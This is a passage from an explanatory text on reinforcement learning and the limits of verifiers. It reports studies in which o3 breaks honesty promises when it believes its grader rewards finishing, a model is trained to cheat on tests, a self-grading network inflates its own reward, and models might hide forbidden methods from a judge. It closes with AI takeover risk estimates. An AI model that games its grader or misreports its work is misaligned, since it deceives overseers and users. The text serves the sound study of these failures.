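Training to a distance of 10 from the starting policy brings a large improvement, but training to 30 leaves the policy worse than it started. Larger reward models, and more data to train them, raised the peak true score. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't raise the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. Stopping at the right time requires a second measure of quality that the policy isn't being trained on.

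These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and their rewards came from a learned judge. Rewards computed by programs can also fail in this way. Verma's book, which covers only such rewards, reports a 2026 run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

One remedy is to use a reward model only to rank answers that are equally correct. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks each group of attempts first by checked correctness and then by a reward model's score for the reasoning. An attempt's advantage depends only on its rank, falling in equal steps from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. Suppose three of six attempts are correct, but the reward model gives its highest score to a wrong one. That attempt comes fourth and gets −0.4, whereas ranking by the reward model alone would have given it +2.

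They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and on judging whether the design of a clinical trial could have biased its results:

| Reward | Bias in trials | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| Reward model only | 54.7% | no usable answers |
| Checked answers only | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Both, with correctness first | 59.5% | 65.2% |
| Programs that check each step | 60.8% | not available |

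The learned judge was useful in a secondary role but unreliable on its own. In trials, checking each step with a program did best on bias, but few tasks have steps that a program can check.

### Models that aim at the grader

The policies so far could exploit the verifier without understanding it. A language model may also reason about what its verifier, or *grader*, rewards, and then aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect, because a model trying to satisfy its grader and a model trying to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards proper behaviour.

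The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They used fine-tuning rather than the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the statement or recognized a test.

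They applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same RL run, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of promises broken:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed would be rewarded. On average, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during RL across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments in which models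 trained on reward hacking later misbehaved on unrelated prompts.

The results come from unfinished versions of one model, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. In a first attempt to replicate the result in another model, the researcher vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong, December 2026). That may be because the two models had different RL training, but one failed replication isn't enough to tell which difference between the models matters.

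### Why varied training may make it worse

The standard fix for a model that has learned a wrong shortcut is more varied training, because a shortcut that works in one setting usually fails in others. Reward-seeking is an exception, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that works in every setting with a grader.

Suppose RL makes 1,000 updates. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times, and so can the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced only 10 times, while the general habit can still be reinforced 1,000 times. The habit can then overtake the local tricks even if it was much rarer at the start.

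Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training can offset a lower initial probability of reward-seeking.

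However, doing what the user wants also works across environments, and models probably do a good deal of it from the start. In the example, it too could receive all 1,000 updates. Reward-seeking grows faster than it only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, so the argument is strongest for training with many different faulty verifiers, and reducing their faults would weaken it. The argument also predicts only which traits become more common, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that several kinds of motivation share the advantage of having a single strategy for every setting. One is pursuing reward only as a means to some long-term goal, though this would need extra reasoning that training never uses and might therefore erode.

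### Correct answers with unused reasoning

Even a perfect verifier of final answers does not check the reasoning behind them. People often want to read that reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer or to find out where it went wrong. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) tested whether RL makes the reasoning worth reading.

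The first measure cut the model's reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer after the first few words, the rest of the reasoning can't have made much difference. The second measure removed the answer from the reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o mini, work out the answer, once with the original question and once without it. If the two results agree, the reasoning is fairly complete by itself. This test is lenient, since a reader can sometimes guess the answer from reasoning that skips steps.

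RL with a score for the final answer improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. But after training, the model depended less on its reasoning in 19 of the tasks, and the reasoning was less complete in 17. Dependence and completeness both improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes and equations and to use them. On some matrix problems, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

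The likely reason is that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning in words. When Yu and colleagues trained it to answer directly, it did about as well on the tasks where its reasoning had become irrelevant. The reasoning earned no additional reward on those tasks, so nothing kept it informative. Written reasoning may be more useful to a larger model on harder problems.

A little SFT on good reasoning before RL raised both measures, and they kept rising during RL. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, required no expert reasoning and did not reduce accuracy. Someone who needs readable reasoning therefore has to train the model on examples of it or include it in the reward.

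### A score for the last step only

When an attempt involves many decisions, a score at the end doesn't show which ones were good. Murphy and Saenz studied this problem with their simulated patients. The agent receives a small penalty for each question it asks, and the simulation is simple enough that the best sequence of questions can be calculated.

When rewarded only for the outcome, the agent often learned to ask one question and then commit to a decision. In one abdominal pain emergency, the best policy collects four findings before starting treatment, but this agent decided after one. The shortcut can raise the average score. If skipping questions adds 0.02 to the score for each of 99 ordinary patients and subtracts 1 for one patient in danger, the total still rises by 0.98.

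In all three training runs, the agent made better decisions when it got extra credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The right amount depended on the task, and too much made the agent ask too many questions. In another experiment, the agent had learned from demonstrations to question patients carefully. RL then raised its average reward by cutting questions, but its results on high-risk patients got worse. The held-out diagnostic cases included only two high-risk patients, so these findings are warnings rather than precise estimates.

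### Outcomes that take years or happen once

In a real clinic, the outcome of a treatment may take months to appear, and doctors can't return a patient to the same starting condition to try another. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, so it can't be used directly. The remaining option is to learn from records of past patients, each with one treatment and one result, but these records can be badly misleading.

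Suppose a drug helps everyone, but doctors give it mostly to the seriously ill. There are 100 serious and 100 mild cases:

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Patients who get the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases | 50% | 30% | 90 of 100 |
| Mild cases | 95% | 90% | 10 of 100 |
| All patients | 54.5% | 84% | 100 of 200 |

A learner that sees only treatments and recoveries will estimate that the drug is harmful and stop prescribing it. If the record includes how ill each patient was, offline RL can compare patients who were similarly ill. If it doesn't, more data won't help, and imitating the doctors is safer. Without data on how ill patients are, an imitation policy would give the drug to half of them at random, which is worse than what the doctors do but better than giving it to nobody.

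Forecasting has clearer outcomes, but scores depend heavily on luck. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q that an event will happen within a year. A common score is 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is highest when q is the true probability, so the rule rewards honest forecasts. But a single result is weak evidence of skill. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores only 0.01 more on average than one who says 60%, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions of this kind.

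Sampling more forecasts for the same question doesn't reduce the noise in the score, because they are all scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, an overconfident forecast of 95% scores higher than the correct one of 70%, and GRPO reinforces it. Only other questions can correct the error, and several questions about the same election help little more than one would, because their outcomes are correlated.

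Waiting a year for each round would also make a run like R1-Zero's, with 10,400 updates, impossible. Developers can train on past events instead, since the results are already known. This works only if those results are missing from the model's pre-training data and from any search results it retrieves. Otherwise, the model can score well without learning to forecast.

Another way to handle a delay is to reward an early sign of success, such as lower blood pressure, instead of waiting years to see whether there are fewer heart attacks. This makes training much faster, but a policy can learn to improve the early sign without improving the real outcome, just as it can with a reward model's score. When outcomes are slow, imitating good experts is therefore often more practical. Their habits may already reflect many years of results, although experts who rarely find out how their decisions turned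 out may have learned little from experience.

### Written checklists

For many tasks, no program can judge a whole answer, but people can write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer needs. A language model can then check the answer against each requirement. Suppose someone asks for a three-item list that names Paris and avoids the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these three requirements gets a reward of 2/3 instead of 0.

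*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of reward with a single yes-or-no judgement. Averaging the items reduces noise. If K items are judged independently, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K), which is 0.025 for a list of ten items, compared with up to 0.25 for a single judgement. The benefit is smaller if the judge makes the same mistake on many items.

Partial credit also changes the goal, because an incomplete answer now earns something. For a wrong answer, they prove that the checklist gives a more accurate update than the single judge if

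$$\left(f'+(t'-f')\Delta\right)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\;\le\;f$$

Here t′ and f′ are the shares of satisfied and unsatisfied items that the judge accepts, f is the share of wrong answers that the single judge accepts, and Δ is the share of items the answer satisfies. For the answer that meets two of three conditions, the left side is 0.53 even if the judge makes no mistakes on single items, so the theorem guarantees an advantage only if the single judge wrongly accepts at least 53% of such answers. For an answer that meets none of the conditions, 8% is enough.

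Checklists did better in practice than this suggests. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, training with checklist rewards raised the score by up to 11.1 points. One language model wrote the lists and another judged the answers, so the reward did not use the test's exact rules. The result depended on the quality of both the lists and the judge. Partial credit also lets GRPO compare attempts that would otherwise all have scored zero. But IFEval's conditions are unusually easy to list, and a rubric for a good novel or a wise business plan would leave out much more.

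### Models that grade themselves

If no better judge is available, a model can score its own answers. Dash and colleagues used one network to both write and judge answers. Such a network can raise its reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently, and without safeguards theirs became more lenient. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself went up. Once the network accepts nearly every answer, all attempts get about the same reward, so the reward no longer helps it learn to write better ones. To prevent this, the researchers kept training the judge on examples with known labels and penalized it for accepting more and more items.

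Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed even the criteria. A small Qwen model scored each of its own answers from 0 to 9, and that score was its reward. The prompts were mostly about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings. Zhong repeated the training 60 times with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, changing only the random seed. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one kind sounded like a party loyalist, and another learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, but it shows that a score has little influence on what a model becomes if the score isn't tied to anything outside the model.

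Self-grading has done much better in maths, where different attempts can be compared by their final answers. One existing method takes the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it. As with the chess networks, this works if errors are scattered and fails if the model tends to make the same mistake. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) improve on it by using the vote's margin:

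- If a large majority agrees, they treat its answer as correct and also use it to train the model as a judge.
- If the attempts are widely scattered, the model checks the leading candidates one by one. If none passes, training skips the problem.
- In between, they use the majority answer without further checks, because checking adds almost nothing there.

When the model's answers were scattered, its own checks picked the right one up to about 5 percentage points more often than the vote did. Over six benchmarks, the method beat plain majority voting by an average of 9.8 points with one attempt per problem and 18.7 with sixteen. On some benchmarks it also beat RL with the correct answers, by up to 5 points. Other parts of the method, such as a reward for varied solutions, probably contributed to that last result, since self-made labels can't be more accurate than the correct ones.

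All the successful versions of self-grading add something that the model can't change by scoring its own answers more leniently, such as labelled examples or agreement between separate attempts. This limits how far self-grading can replace an outside verifier.

### Whether imitation is safer

These failures support a safety argument for imitation. A model trained to imitate people mostly does what people do, so its plans tend to be familiar and people know how to look for its mistakes. RL searches for whatever scores well, including strategies that no person would use or expect, and a more capable learner can find more of them.

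In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one side argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens any reasoning that is good at achieving them, which favours a model that thinks the end justifies the means. A commenter replies that this results from the choice of reward, not from RL itself. A reward can also depend on how the model reached its result, for example by giving no credit for a good outcome that came from a forbidden method. But someone must then judge the methods, and a model might learn to hide them from the judge.

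The main reply to the case for imitation is that imitation also copies human faults. People lie, cut corners and overlook dangers, and the cloning loss treats these actions like any others. A copy can also have faults its experts lacked, such as making up facts where the experts knew the answer. Even if a harmful action has a probability of only one in a million in the human data, a faithful copy that handles a billion requests will take it about 1,000 times. Removing such examples from the data helps, but someone has to judge which actions are bad, which amounts to scoring them.

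The protection offered by a penalty for departing from human behaviour, as in human-regularized RL, depends heavily on the penalty's strength. Suppose a fault in the verifier gives the same one-in-a-million action 1 point more than ordinary behaviour. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the best policy takes the action about 2% of the time. Halving the penalty to λ = 0.05 raises this to 99.8%.

RL can also train good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of training for traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary RL run at OpenAI. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model given the same amount of RL without this addition. Training the traits only in conversations about health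 improved behaviour in other fields too. The model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts.

This is good evidence that RL doesn't have to make models less honest. It doesn't show that RL is safer than imitation, because the comparison model also had RL and nobody trained a third model on demonstrations of the same traits. The tests also share a weakness, since a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it should still do well on them. For example, Højmark and colleagues' late version of o3 kept 91% of its promises when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

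Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RL from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much starker warning in November 2026, when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by describing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In such a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals, and people would have no more power to stop them than a private citizen has to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano put the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). According to Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*), the worry is closely tied to training, which rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

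The probabilities are one expert's judgement, and no experiment described here could confirm them. The mechanism is better supported, because reward hacking is well documented and the o3 results show a model putting what the grader would reward above what its developers want. Predicting a takeover from this requires further assumptions, above all that systems become far more capable and that the tendency survives safety training. The failed replication on Olmo 3 shows that RL doesn't always produce the tendency.

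In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. This doubt is worth taking seriously partly because people can't build a strict verifier for work they can't judge, and by the arithmetic above, the hardest tasks need the strictest verifiers. Returning to imitation would avoid that problem only if the demonstrations came from people. Many now come from models trained by RL, and a student can copy those models' habits along with their solutions.
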